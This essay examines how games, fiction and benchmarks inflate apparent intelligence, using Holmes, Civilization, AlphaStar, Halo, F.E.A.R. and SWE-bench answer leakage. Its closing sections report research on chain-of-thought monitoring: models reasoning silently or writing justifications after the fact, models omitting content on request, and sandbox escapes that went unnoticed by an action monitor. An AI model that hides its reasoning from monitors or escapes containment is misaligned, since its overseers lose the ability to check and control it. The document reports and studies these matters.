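In Conan Doyle's *The Red-Headed League*, a London pawnbroker named Jabez Wilson tells Holmes that a society for red-headed men paid him four pounds a week to sit in an office from ten to two and copy out the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. After eight weeks, he found the office locked and a card announcing the end of the League. Wilson's assistant, who showed him the League's advertisement, works for half wages and keeps disappearing into the cellar, supposedly to develop photographs.

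Holmes takes Watson to the shop, thumps the pavement with his stick, and asks the assistant for directions. Afterwards he tells Watson he wanted to see the knees of the man's trousers. When Watson asks what he saw, Holmes answers, "What I expected to see." Round the corner he lists the neighbouring businesses, which include a bank. That night they wait in the bank's cellar with a policeman and the chairman of directors, and two thieves come up through the floor. The assistant had dug a tunnel, and the League existed to keep Wilson out of the way.

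Before the ambush, Watson feels stupid because he thinks he has heard and seen everything Holmes has. But he did not notice that the knees of the assistant's trousers were worn, wrinkled and stained from digging, and he never describes them as he narrates the story. Both men heard Wilson describe the assistant, but only Holmes recognised him as John Clay, a notorious criminal.

Holmes deserves some credit, because someone who saw the trousers would still have to think of a tunnel. Readers could guess at one too, since they know about the cellar, the half wages, Wilson's regular absences and the bank. But if Watson had described the trouser knees in the scene at the shop door, many more readers would probably have solved the mystery before Holmes explained it.

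Conan Doyle knew he was withholding facts that readers needed. *Holmes the crooked man* (2025) points out that Holmes scolds Watson for this at the start of "The Crooked Man", complaining that his stories depend on it for their effect. The novelist Kingsley Amis also admitted that the Holmes stories seldom play fair, according to Clive James in *The Sherlockologists*.

Wilson's reaction shows how much the effect depends on ignorance. When they meet, Holmes announces that Wilson has done manual labour, takes snuff, is a Freemason, has been to China and has lately done a lot of writing. Wilson is astonished. Holmes then points to Wilson's large right hand, breastpin, tattoo and shiny cuff, and Wilson laughs that there was "nothing in it, after all". Holmes grumbles in Latin that people think anything unknown is magnificent. Wilson is now too dismissive, because an inference can be hard to make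 even if it is easy to follow once explained.

Holmes also predicts that the thieves will come that night. He reasons that they closed the League because the tunnel was ready, and that a Saturday robbery would give them two days to escape. His reasoning is sensible, but real thieves might have waited or hit a water pipe.

An author can give a fictional schemer even more help of this kind. Like the character who calls the coin flip correctly, a villain can wait on exactly the road a fugitive will take, because the author already knows the route.

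### Discounts, free units and instant Wonders

Computer opponents in strategy games have similar advantages. In the Civilization series, players take turns to build rival empires on a map that is mostly hidden at first (the "fog of war"). Soren Johnson, who worked on the third and fourth games, described in *Our Cheatin’ Hearts* (Game Developer, 2009) which advantages players accepted and which made them angry.

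Players can think for as long as they like, so a program gains nothing by being faster. On harder levels, Civilization instead gives the program increasingly large discounts on units, buildings and technology. Johnson reported that the discounts never caused much resentment. Their effect on any one turn was too small to notice, and players who looked into the details usually understood why the program needed them.

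Players can easily mistake a computer opponent's production discount for good planning. A Wonder is a special building that only one empire can have. Suppose one takes 600 units of production, and the player and the opponent each produce 20 a turn. The player needs 30 turns, but an opponent with a 20% discount needs only 480 units and finishes in 24. A player who loses the race by six turns may well conclude that the opponent started earlier or managed its cities better.

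Players did resent two other advantages. In the original game, the program could create free units under the fog of war, and its empires occasionally received a whole Wonder at once, which could waste many turns of a player's work. Johnson wrote that losing a Wonder to steady discounts was acceptable, but losing it to an instant gift "felt entirely different".

He attributed such reactions more to human irrationality than to any objective standard of fairness. That seems slightly unfair to the players. The instant Wonder was much better evidence of cheating, because an honest rival could have finished a Wonder six turns early but could not have produced one from nothing.

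Players also complained about tactics they used themselves. In Civilization III, computer empires sold technology to poor neighbours for whatever gold they could get, as a shrewd human would. This kept the computer empires at about the same level, and players suspected a cartel against them. Johnson's team had already made the program's diplomacy ignore whether a rival was human. For the next game, the team limited trade between computer empires.

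A program that can see the hidden map may appear to have foresight. According to a player on the forum thread *In-Game AI*, computer opponents before Civilization IV could see hidden units and undiscovered resources. An opponent could found a city on seemingly worthless hills where iron would appear centuries later. The player said that Civilization IV replaced this hidden information with openly disclosed bonuses.

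Extra resources can also bring extra information. *Fairness in computer AI*, a post on the *Sins of a Solar Empire* forum, apparently by one of the space strategy game's makers, denies that the computer player knows where the good planets are and says anyone can test this with the demo. But it concedes that the openly advertised bonuses at the top levels probably make the computer player's sensors so powerful that it has no real fog of war.

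Johnson addressed players' suspicion by showing them the rules. Racing games often secretly speed up computer-driven cars that fall behind, and players who notice feel cheated. *Mario Kart* openly gives better items to whoever is at the back, and players accept this because the same rule helps them.

### An opponent that played fair

*Puzzle Quest* had the opposite problem. A player and a computer opponent take turns lining up three or more matching pieces on a shared board. The matched pieces disappear and new ones fall in from above. Sometimes three new pieces happen to match, which scores again without another move. Johnson put the odds at about 2%, as expected with seven equally likely kinds of piece (1/7 × 1/7). Over 50 such drops, an opponent has about a 64% chance of at least one such match. The program had no control over these matches, but many players were convinced that it did.

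Steve Fawkner, who created the game, had heard the same complaint from testers before its release. In *AI cheating in Gems of War*, he recalls that his team logged every lucky drop and asked testers to rate the computer's luck from 1 to 9, with 5 meaning equal luck. Testers gave the computer a 7 when the two sides had been about equally lucky, and a 5 only when they had received about twice as many lucky drops as the computer.

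In a second round, ten testers counted lucky drops themselves. Only one counted accurately for both sides. The other nine undercounted their own, and five of those also overcounted the computer's. Fawkner attributes this to people's tendency to remember bad experiences more vividly. If the testers were counting as they played, forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may also have mistaken some of their own luck for good play. The direction of the error is clear, although the sample was small and Fawkner was working from memory.

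The developers eventually released code from the series so that players could inspect it. In a later forum thread about another of their games, titled *Dear devs, please fix your cheating AI on console*, a developer wrote that many players had inspected the code and confirmed that the program had not cheated.

### Ten questions

Few judges get to read the code. Usually they see only a result, which depends on skill, information and resources together.

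Suppose a judge draws a number from 1 to 1,024 at random. Players ask yes-or-no questions, one per turn, and then name the number. Three players each get it right after ten turns. The first halves the possibilities every time, starting with "Is it greater than 512?" The second guesses the numbers one by one but is allowed 103 questions per turn, enough to cover all 1,024 in ten turns. The third has seen the number and asks ten questions for show. The first succeeded by skill, the second with extra resources and the third with secret information, but someone who hears only the result can't tell them apart.

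If a player needed only one question every time, the judge could tell that something was wrong. Each answer is either yes or no, so q questions can produce at most 2^q different series of answers. Each series leads the player to name one number, so the player can be right about at most 2^q of the 1,024 numbers:

chance of success after q questions ≤ 2^q / 1,024

This limit is 1/512 after one question, 1/2 after nine, and 1 only after ten. A player who isn't cheating would have at most a 1 in 262,144 chance of succeeding twice in a row after one question each. The limit applies to every mind, so a judge with no talent for the game could use it to catch a superintelligence that had seen the number.

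A player who beats the limit must have got information from somewhere other than the answers, but the judge can't tell where. The player may have peeked, or may have been skilled enough to read the judge's face. A shrewd player might also guess the number if the judge chose a favourite instead of drawing one at random. The third player, who wasted ten questions on purpose, never beat the limit.

Wordle, an online game in which players have six attempts to guess the day's five-letter word, provides a real example. Dilger (2023) collected data on first guesses over four months. A random choice from the 2,315 possible answers is right 0.043% of the time, or 0.066% if the player avoids the 800 or so words already used. But every day, at least 0.2% of players, about 4,000 people, got the word on their first attempt. By this reckoning, at least two-thirds of these players already knew the answer.

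Thousands of players always start with a favourite word such as EARTH, so Dilger checked how popular the less common answers had been as first guesses on earlier days, where he had the data. Each was among the 80 most common first guesses on the day it was the answer, but none had ranked in the top 200 before. This shows that many players cheated, but not which ones, because an honest player who got lucky has the same score.

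### AlphaStar under two sets of rules

Nobody knows a similar limit for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Judging skill in such a game requires giving both sides the same information and resources, which is harder than it sounds.

In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO was not playing his usual faction. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program received a list of all the units visible to its side anywhere on the map. The fog of war still applied to it, but it did not have to move a camera, whereas human players can see only one screenful in detail at a time.

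The program also had an advantage in speed, even though it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, he peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early on by switching back and forth between his workers and a building, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, while giving precise orders to individual units.

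Professionals usually peaked at between 200 and 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but said this was hard to establish because nobody can cleanly separate useful actions from wasted ones.

DeepMind concluded that its program had won the matches by making better decisions. Another version it had trained, which had to move a camera, did almost as well in internal rankings. But in January 2019 MaNa beat a prototype of that version in a live game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that the program had lost once it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages.

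The prototype may have lost that one game because it had trained for only half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa, or because MaNa had found a weakness that all the versions shared. Korzekwa thought the camera and the shorter training were the more likely causes.

DeepMind then worked out new terms with professional players and the game's publisher. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches. The new version viewed the game through an in-game camera and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously in public ranked matches, as all three factions.

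Under these terms, the final version won 61 of its 90 games. Its ratings with the three factions were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues used the same method to calculate a rating of 6,334 for TLO, who had lost all five of his games to the earlier version. TLO said the new terms felt very fair, though he was a co-author of the study.

The change of rules can't account for the whole difference, because the later program had to learn three factions instead of one, and TLO's rating presumably came from his usual faction. In a separate experiment that isolated the effect of the camera, early versions that had only learned to imitate human games played the strongest ordinary computer opponent in the test. They won 96% of their games without a camera and 87% with one. By the Elo formula, seeing the whole map was worth about 220 points.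 The effect against a professional might have been larger or smaller.

More speed didn't always help, however. New versions trained with no limit on actions were weaker than versions trained with the limit. The researchers suggested that the unlimited versions had spent their training perfecting how they controlled individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

### Tests whose answers had leaked

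An AI model can also gain an unfair advantage on a test if the problems appeared in its training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model must fix each bug without seeing the tests that will grade its work. But the original fixes are public, and AI developers often train models on public code.

OpenAI put together the coding test SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and said in February 2026 that it no longer trusted it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. One model reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

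OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
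| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail the tests.

A judge can use these flaws to estimate roughly how high a model could score honestly. They affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that could pass none of those would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, below that limit, so it would not have raised suspicion.

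OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting might have been added around version 4.1. Like the player who needs only one question, it had information that the problem didn't supply.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Leaked answers may not have caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, and some successes may have been good guesses. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how much this added to their scores.

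OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks were broken too. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had tests that would accept an incomplete repair, but the review found only about 30 such tasks. For the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered what the graders required, or the tasks were less broken than the reviewers thought. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems for testing models.

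## Toughness, speech and other signs of thought

Besides using discounts and leaked answers to improve a mind's results, designers and writers can add signs that an opponent or character has noticed something, wants something or is following a plan. These signs usually take much less work to produce than the thinking they suggest.

In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, *Halo* developers Butcher and Griesemer explained how their team had made the science-fiction shooting game's enemies seem intelligent. They opened by saying that they didn't know how to make enemies intelligent, but could offer tips on making them appear so.

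### Enemies that players could read

Players in *Halo* fight the Covenant, an alliance of alien species. Butcher and Griesemer wanted players to understand what these enemies were doing, so they avoided hidden states, which are conditions in the program that change an enemy's behaviour without showing on the screen. They argued that an enemy seems much less smart if players can't tell why it made a decision.

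The team gave enemies gestures, postures and speech that matched their decisions, and made them turn to look at whatever had their attention. Each species also had a simple character that players could learn quickly. Grunts are cowards who hide when someone aims at them, while Elites are aggressive and charge when badly hurt.

Each enemy acted only on what it had perceived for itself, so players could fool it. The program could have given every enemy the player's position. Butcher and Griesemer also rejected random behaviour. Enemies reacted consistently, and fights varied because players acted differently. For example, an alien that always dives away from grenades will dive in different directions depending on where the player throws them.

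Enemies also need room to show intelligence. A fight in a corridor involves little strategy, so the designers built spaces with several connected routes that let enemies attack the player from the side. Each group held a large territory until a trigger, such as a certain number of deaths, made it fall back to a smaller position. This was enough for about 80% of the fights. Players imagined some of the strategy themselves. The designers mostly faked objectives such as guarding a power switch, but players would assume that aliens standing near one were protecting it until the aliens did something that proved otherwise.

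Isla (2005, *GDC 2005 Proceeding*) set a strict standard of readability for the game's sequel. An untrained observer should be able to guess an enemy's internal state, explain its actions and predict them. By Vinge's Principle, nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do, so an enemy that meets the standard can't be much smarter than the player. If an alien made a manoeuvre as deep as Deep Blue's quiet bishop move, most players would think it was wandering off in the middle of a fight. Readable intentions can persuade players that an opponent is thinking, but they are less suited to suggesting that it thinks better than the players do.

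### Tougher enemies seemed smarter

Bungie, the studio that made *Halo*, regularly brought in 25 to 35 people who had never played the game, let them play for an hour and then surveyed them. Butcher and Griesemer showed the results of two such tests, one with weak enemies and one with tough ones.

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
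| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

The two developers summed this up as "Tougher = Smarter". They presented the results under the heading "Lifespan", so the main change was presumably that enemies took longer to kill. They didn't list every difference between the versions, and the team may also have changed other things, such as how much damage enemies did. A designer writing for Game Developer similarly reports that health is the biggest difference between enemies on the finished game's easiest and hardest settings. But on the hardest setting, enemies also shoot more accurately and do more damage.

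The groups were small. The percentages for the weak enemies are consistent with 25 players, two of whom answered "very intelligent" and five "not intelligent". Those for the tough enemies are consistent with about 28 players, twelve of whom answered "very intelligent". If these counts are right, chance alone would produce a gap this large in "very intelligent" answers less than 1% of the time.

Extra toughness could raise the ratings in two ways. First, an enemy that survives longer has more time to show what it can do. Suppose an alien does something noticeably clever about once every ten seconds, at random moments. It has a 26% chance of doing so at least once if it survives for three seconds, and a 70% chance if it survives for twelve. On this explanation, extra toughness helped players see decision-making that was already in the program.

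Alternatively, players may treat difficulty itself as a sign of intelligence. Butcher and Griesemer believed that players assume easy enemies are dumb, and the number of players who found the game too easy fell from about nine to none. The two tests can't separate these explanations. A designer could try to separate them by making the enemies' weapons more powerful without changing how long the enemies live. If players still thought the enemies were smarter, the reason could not be that they had more time to watch them.

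A program that makes the same decisions can look smarter if its soldiers are harder to kill. To judge its decisions, players would have to compare opponents with equal health and weapons.

### A pause and a panic

Early versions of *Halo*'s enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising a threat. The designers had added the pause so that players could attack first, or retreat if they were outmatched. Players thought it was a bug and said it made the enemies look dumb, so the team removed it.

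People also need a moment to recognise a threat, so the pause arguably made the aliens more lifelike. The fan-site writer Wu (2007), in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, noted that Bungie later restored the pause for one kind of enemy, the Jackal snipers. According to Wu, this made one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* far more enjoyable in *Halo 3*.

Players also missed reasoning that was there. When an Elite died, the Grunts it was leading ran away, but at first nobody noticed. The team kept adding clues. In the released game, every Grunt fled every time, screaming and waving its hands above its head, and half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" Even so, one of the speakers estimated that less than a third of players connected the Grunts' flight with the Elite's death.

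Isla had the same experience with the later games. According to Game Developer, he told *Hyper* magazine that the team had to overplay the enemies' behaviour to get players' attention during frantic fights.

The Grunts' rule has only one step, which is to panic when their leader dies. If a plan had three steps as obvious as this one, and a third of players noticed each step independently, only one player in 27 would notice all three. Most players will therefore give a programmer little credit for an enemy's subtle plan, and some may even complain about a bug.

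### Soldiers who talked

The shooting game *F.E.A.R.* (2005) became famous for enemy soldiers who seemed to work together. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) described how he had programmed them. The soldiers did plan their actions, but much of their teamwork was an illusion.

Each soldier has a set of goals, such as patrolling or killing an enemy, and tries to satisfy the most important one. Each action he can take has preconditions, which must hold before he can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Attacking requires a loaded weapon and leaves the target dead. Reloading leaves the weapon loaded. A soldier with an empty gun can therefore plan to reload and then attack, although no programmer wrote that sequence for him. Each action also has a numerical weight, and the program searches for the sequence that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight.

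If a plan fails, the program makes another for the soldier, which is modest but real problem solving. In Orkin's example, a soldier sees the player through a doorway, and the player holds the door shut. The soldier tries to open the door and fails. The program records the failure and plans again, so he kicks the door. When that fails too, he dives through a window and attacks at close range.

A separate part of the program groups nearby soldiers into squads and gives them orders. Orkin described four simple squad behaviours. In one, a soldier fires to pin the player down while the others run for cover. He then admitted that the game had no complex squad behaviours. Flanking, for example, was an accident of the map, although a designer's diary on GameSpot had promised before the game's release that opponents would "flank you". When the player makes a soldier's cover useless, the squad program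 orders him to another known cover position. If a wall is in the way, he may take a back route and come out at the player's side. This looks like a flanking attack, but the program is only moving him to cover.

The soldiers' shouted lines made such accidents look deliberate. The program chose each line only after it had decided what the soldiers would do, so a shouted order was just commentary on a decision already made. Yet one player wrote on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told".

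Some lines described things that never happened. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, but Orkin's team gave him no way to summon them. More enemies are sure to appear as the player goes further into the level, and the player assumes they came in answer to the call. A soldier who fails to move under fire looks stupid, so the game has him shout "I've got nowhere to go!", which makes him appear to have considered the alternatives.

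Orkin's later chapter, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, gives the team's motto as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." He noted that game developers mostly remember *F.E.A.R.* for its planning system, but reviews and forum posts show that the coordinated squads struck players most. Some of that coordination was real, as when one soldier fired to protect another. The soldiers announced real and imaginary manoeuvres in the same voices, so players could not tell them apart by listening.

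A player could test whether the soldiers' speech reflects real plans. If the player kills the last soldier before he can speak, the "reinforcements" should turn up anyway. The player could also look for places where the only free cover is behind the soldiers. A squad that wanted to flank would still try to come round the side, but these soldiers would back away. Most players are too busy fighting to try such tests.

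### An adaptive opponent that didn't exist

Players can also find intelligence in a game because they have been told to expect it. Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested this in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* using *Don't Starve*, a survival game in which players gather materials and avoid monsters in a world that is randomly generated for each new game.

In their first study, 21 students played twice for 20 minutes. The researchers told them that an adaptive AI would adjust the world to their skill in one of the sessions, but there was no such AI and both worlds were random. On a questionnaire about immersion, the feeling of deep involvement in a game, the students gave the supposedly adaptive session an average score of 119.9 and the ordinary one 111.9.

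Players who compare two sessions might look for differences, so the second study gave each person only one session. The researchers told half of 40 new players about the adaptive AI and the other half nothing. The average score was 124.2 for the players who were told and 116.0 for the others. In each study, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than one time in 50.

Immersion isn't a judgement of intelligence, but players in the second study also answered a question about whether the game changed if they did too well or too badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had heard about the adaptive AI averaged 3.2, and the others averaged 1.9.

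The players gave detailed accounts. One had let a spider run away on the first night, then met three that charged on the second, and thought the game had changed its tactics in response. Others believed it was placing materials where they needed them or moving useful things further away. In the first study, eleven people found the "adaptive" session harder and ten found it easier. Both experiences fit a game that adjusts to the player, because it might challenge a strong player or help a struggling one. Almost anything that happened would have seemed to confirm the idea, so the players' experiences were not good evidence for it.

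Some players may have wanted to please the researchers, a problem the second study did not remove. A few remained doubtful, including one who wrote that the objects felt random and that it was hard to tell whether anything had changed. In the first study, the difference in immersion was larger among people who had never heard of adaptive AI, but there were only five of them.

Nothing was adapting to the players, so there was not even a lesser mind for them to overrate. To find that out, they would have needed to play repeatedly, deliberately changing their style each time, and compare the results with those from a version they knew was random.

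### Admiration that wears off

Many players end up running something like this experiment simply by playing for a long time. The critic Tom Chick described the result on a 2009 podcast about *Empire: Total War*, a strategy game about rival colonial powers. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, quotes him at length. Chick disliked the game at first because the manual was terrible, then grew fond of it as he learned how it worked. His fondness peaked when he felt he had figured the game out, then fell as he began to notice that the computer opponents were bad at it.

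One fault was that the computer could not coordinate armies and fleets well enough to invade effectively by sea. A new player has no reason to suspect this, because a competent England might not have invaded yet either. The evidence builds up slowly. If a competent England would take each good chance to invade with probability 20%, it would still pass up five in a row with probability 33%, so the player can't conclude much after five missed chances. The probability that it would pass up 20 in a row is about 1%.

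Johnson points out that once players are sure what the program can't do, they play the rest of the game differently. They can leave their coasts undefended and treat a naval power as harmless, and they no longer think like a queen who fears her neighbours.

Johnson argues that this problem is worst in games where the computer has to play by the same rules as the person, and he counts *Halo* among these games. He recommends leaving out anything the computer can't handle. In *Rise of Nations*, soldiers who reach the shore turn into boats, so the computer never has to organise transport ships. Authors do something similar when they give a character only problems the character can solve. But in the game, the player faces the same simplified problem, so the computer's competence within it is real.

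The parabola is one critic's account of his own experience, though Johnson expects many veteran players to recognise it. It applies only when the opponent is weak. A person can play chess against Stockfish for a lifetime without its mistakes becoming obvious. Admiration that lasts through long experience is therefore better evidence of the opponent's strength than a first impression, provided the player keeps trying new things.

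Readers of a novel can't test its characters in new situations. Someone who reads *The Player of Games* five times sees the Minds face the same situations every time, and can never find out how they would have handled another empire.

### Explanations that come after the answer

Explanations can make a character's thinking seem completely open to readers. In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Holmes meets Watson for the first time and remarks that Watson has been in Afghanistan. He later explains that Watson looked like a doctor with a military bearing. Watson's face was dark but his wrists were pale, so he had come from the tropics. His haggard face and stiff left arm suggested illness and injury. Holmes asked himself where in the tropics an English army doctor could have suffered so much, and concluded that it was Afghanistan.

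The last step is weak, because British troops had recently fought in southern Africa too. Holmes also says he reached his conclusion "without being conscious of intermediate steps", though he insists that there were some. So by his own account, the explanation he gives Watson is a reconstruction, and a man who had made a lucky guess could have offered the same one.

Conan Doyle first decided that Watson had been in Afghanistan, then chose a tan and a stiff arm as clues. Holmes's explanation, like the soldiers' lines in *F.E.A.R.*, was added after the outcome had been decided.

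An explanation can show that an answer is right without describing how someone found it. Mathematicians often publish proofs that leave out how they discovered the theorem. Suppose the character who named the factors of 8,051 explains that the number is a difference of two squares, 90² − 7². Anyone can confirm that this gives the right factors, but a character who had memorised them could give the same explanation.

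A judge can test whether the character really used this method by working out which other numbers it would make easy or hard to factor. In this method, you subtract the number from the first square at or above it, then from each larger square in turn, until the result is itself a square. For 9,991 the first square works, because 9,991 = 100² − 3² = 97 × 103. For 8,063, which is 11 × 733, you would have to try 283 squares. Dividing by each prime number in turn would instead take 25 divisions for 9,991 and only five for 8,063. The character's explanation is probably true if the character is quick with 9,991 and slow with 8,063, and probably false if the character can't factor either number.

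A reader can't give a fictional character a new number, so this test works only on real minds.

### A genius's inner monologue

A writer can seem to go further by putting the reader inside the character's head. Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) is one of the most admired attempts to do this with a mind far smarter than the author's. The narrator, Leon Greco, receives an experimental hormone that repairs his brain after an accident. Further doses make him smarter and smarter, and he describes the change as it happens.

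Greco reports that he sees patterns everywhere, masters subjects with little effort and can read other people's reactions in detail. He finds ordinary language too limited for his thoughts and begins to design a new one. Chiang describes this language but doesn't have to write in it. Near the end, Greco faces a rival with the same enhancement, who destroys him by speaking a single word. The word works because Greco comprehends what it means for him. The reader sees the word, which is the story's title, but doesn't learn what Greco comprehends.

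First-person narration makes this persuasive because readers usually assume that a narrator who describes a thought has had it. But Greco spends nearly all of his monologue describing his thinking, and very little of it contains thoughts that an ordinary person could not have, which is hard to avoid given Vinge's Law.

A deluded man who believed he had become a genius could write many of the same sentences. Greco's actions do more than his monologue to persuade the reader that he isn't deluded. He evades the CIA, for example, and his rival takes him seriously as a threat. The author has declared these results, and the monologue still relies on them to be convincing. The monologue does give a sense of what such a mind might be like from the inside, which results alone cannot do, although nobody can check whether that sense is accurate.

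### What AI models write down

AI language models also produce a kind of inner monologue. Before answering a hard question, a current model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. Developers often have a second model check this text and the first model's actions for signs of misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

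A language model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. A soldier's shout in *F.E.A.R.*, by contrast, has no effect on the decision it describes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. They warned that the method would miss some cases and that changes in how developers build models might weaken it.

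AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning is weakening, partly because models can do more without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems were, not of how long the models took. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers had already noticed that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text.

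When a model can solve a problem silently, it could settle on the answer first and then write a justification, much as Conan Doyle did. On harder problems, where the model needs the written steps, the text may still not reveal its real reasons, just as an accountant may need to write down every sum but not write down why one payment is missing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It distinguished three levels at which a model might need its written reasoning and found monitoring failures at all three.

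A judge may use a model's written reasoning to predict its answers to related questions, as with the 9,991 test, or to detect that something, such as a misleading hint, has influenced its answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured how well reasoning served both purposes in models trained to reason more briefly. The shorter reasoning was mostly worse for predicting related answers, but it still usually revealed the influences.

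AISI also asked models to omit certain content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. All the models had explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often a model would hide something on its own.

A monitor that looks only at a model's actions, and not its reasoning, can also miss escapes. AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, while such a monitor watched. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures count only actual attempts, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its test rounds. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the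 most complicated actions.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Training might reverse part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for including as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. This substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also made the behaviour of unaffected models easier for monitors to predict. In some of the affected models, direct training pressure to satisfy a monitor had caused the problem. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that won people's approval, it learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

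## Minds shown at less than full strength

An author can also declare a character superhuman and then give a reason why the character performs at a level the author can write. Vinge advises showing a superman as a child or in disguise. In the passage that Arbital reproduces, he adds that an author could write about the superman after he has gone senile, an option Campbell never mentioned to him. Vinge had seen this done "to very amusing effect" in an episode of the television comedy *Quark*.

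Vinge saw the same trick in other writers' work. He told Strange Horizons that hard science fiction writers often introduce something that keeps superhuman minds offstage or constrains them, so that the story can still be about "human-size characters".

### Children and disguises

Vinge's example of a superhuman child came from Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*. Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps 10* summarizes the book's first story, "In Hiding", which appeared in Campbell's magazine *Astounding* in 1948. A school psychologist discovers that Tim, a boy with a B average, is far cleverer than his grades suggest. Tim learned very early that people resent anyone more intelligent than they are, so he pretends to be ordinary. He uses false names to take college courses by post, sell stories to magazines and write articles for journals.

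Plenty of adults could do everything on that list. It is astonishing only because Tim is a boy, so Shiras never had to portray abilities beyond an intelligent adult's. The stories imply that Tim and children like him have IQs above 150. Testers of the time commonly calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 150 did as well as an average fifteen-year-old. Most novelists can outthink an average fifteen-year-old. The device stops working when the child grows up, because an adult Tim would have to do something other adults can't.

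Portraying a superhuman mind as a child also fails if the child says something supposedly profound. In an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Ted Chiang writes that J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence. In the novel, a man named Challis talks with the child prodigy Victor Stott and is then terrified by the thought that once everything is known, nobody will have a reason to do anything. Chiang doubts that any scientist believes this. Readers who agree with Chiang may think less of Victor than they would have if the novel had left the idea unstated.

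Vinge's example of a story about a disguised superman was Campbell's own "The Idealists", which Author Wars' *The Idealists* dates to 1954. A disguise lets the author write mostly ordinary behaviour, but occasional slips then have to provide all the evidence of superiority. "In Hiding", for example, depends on someone seeing through Tim's B grades.

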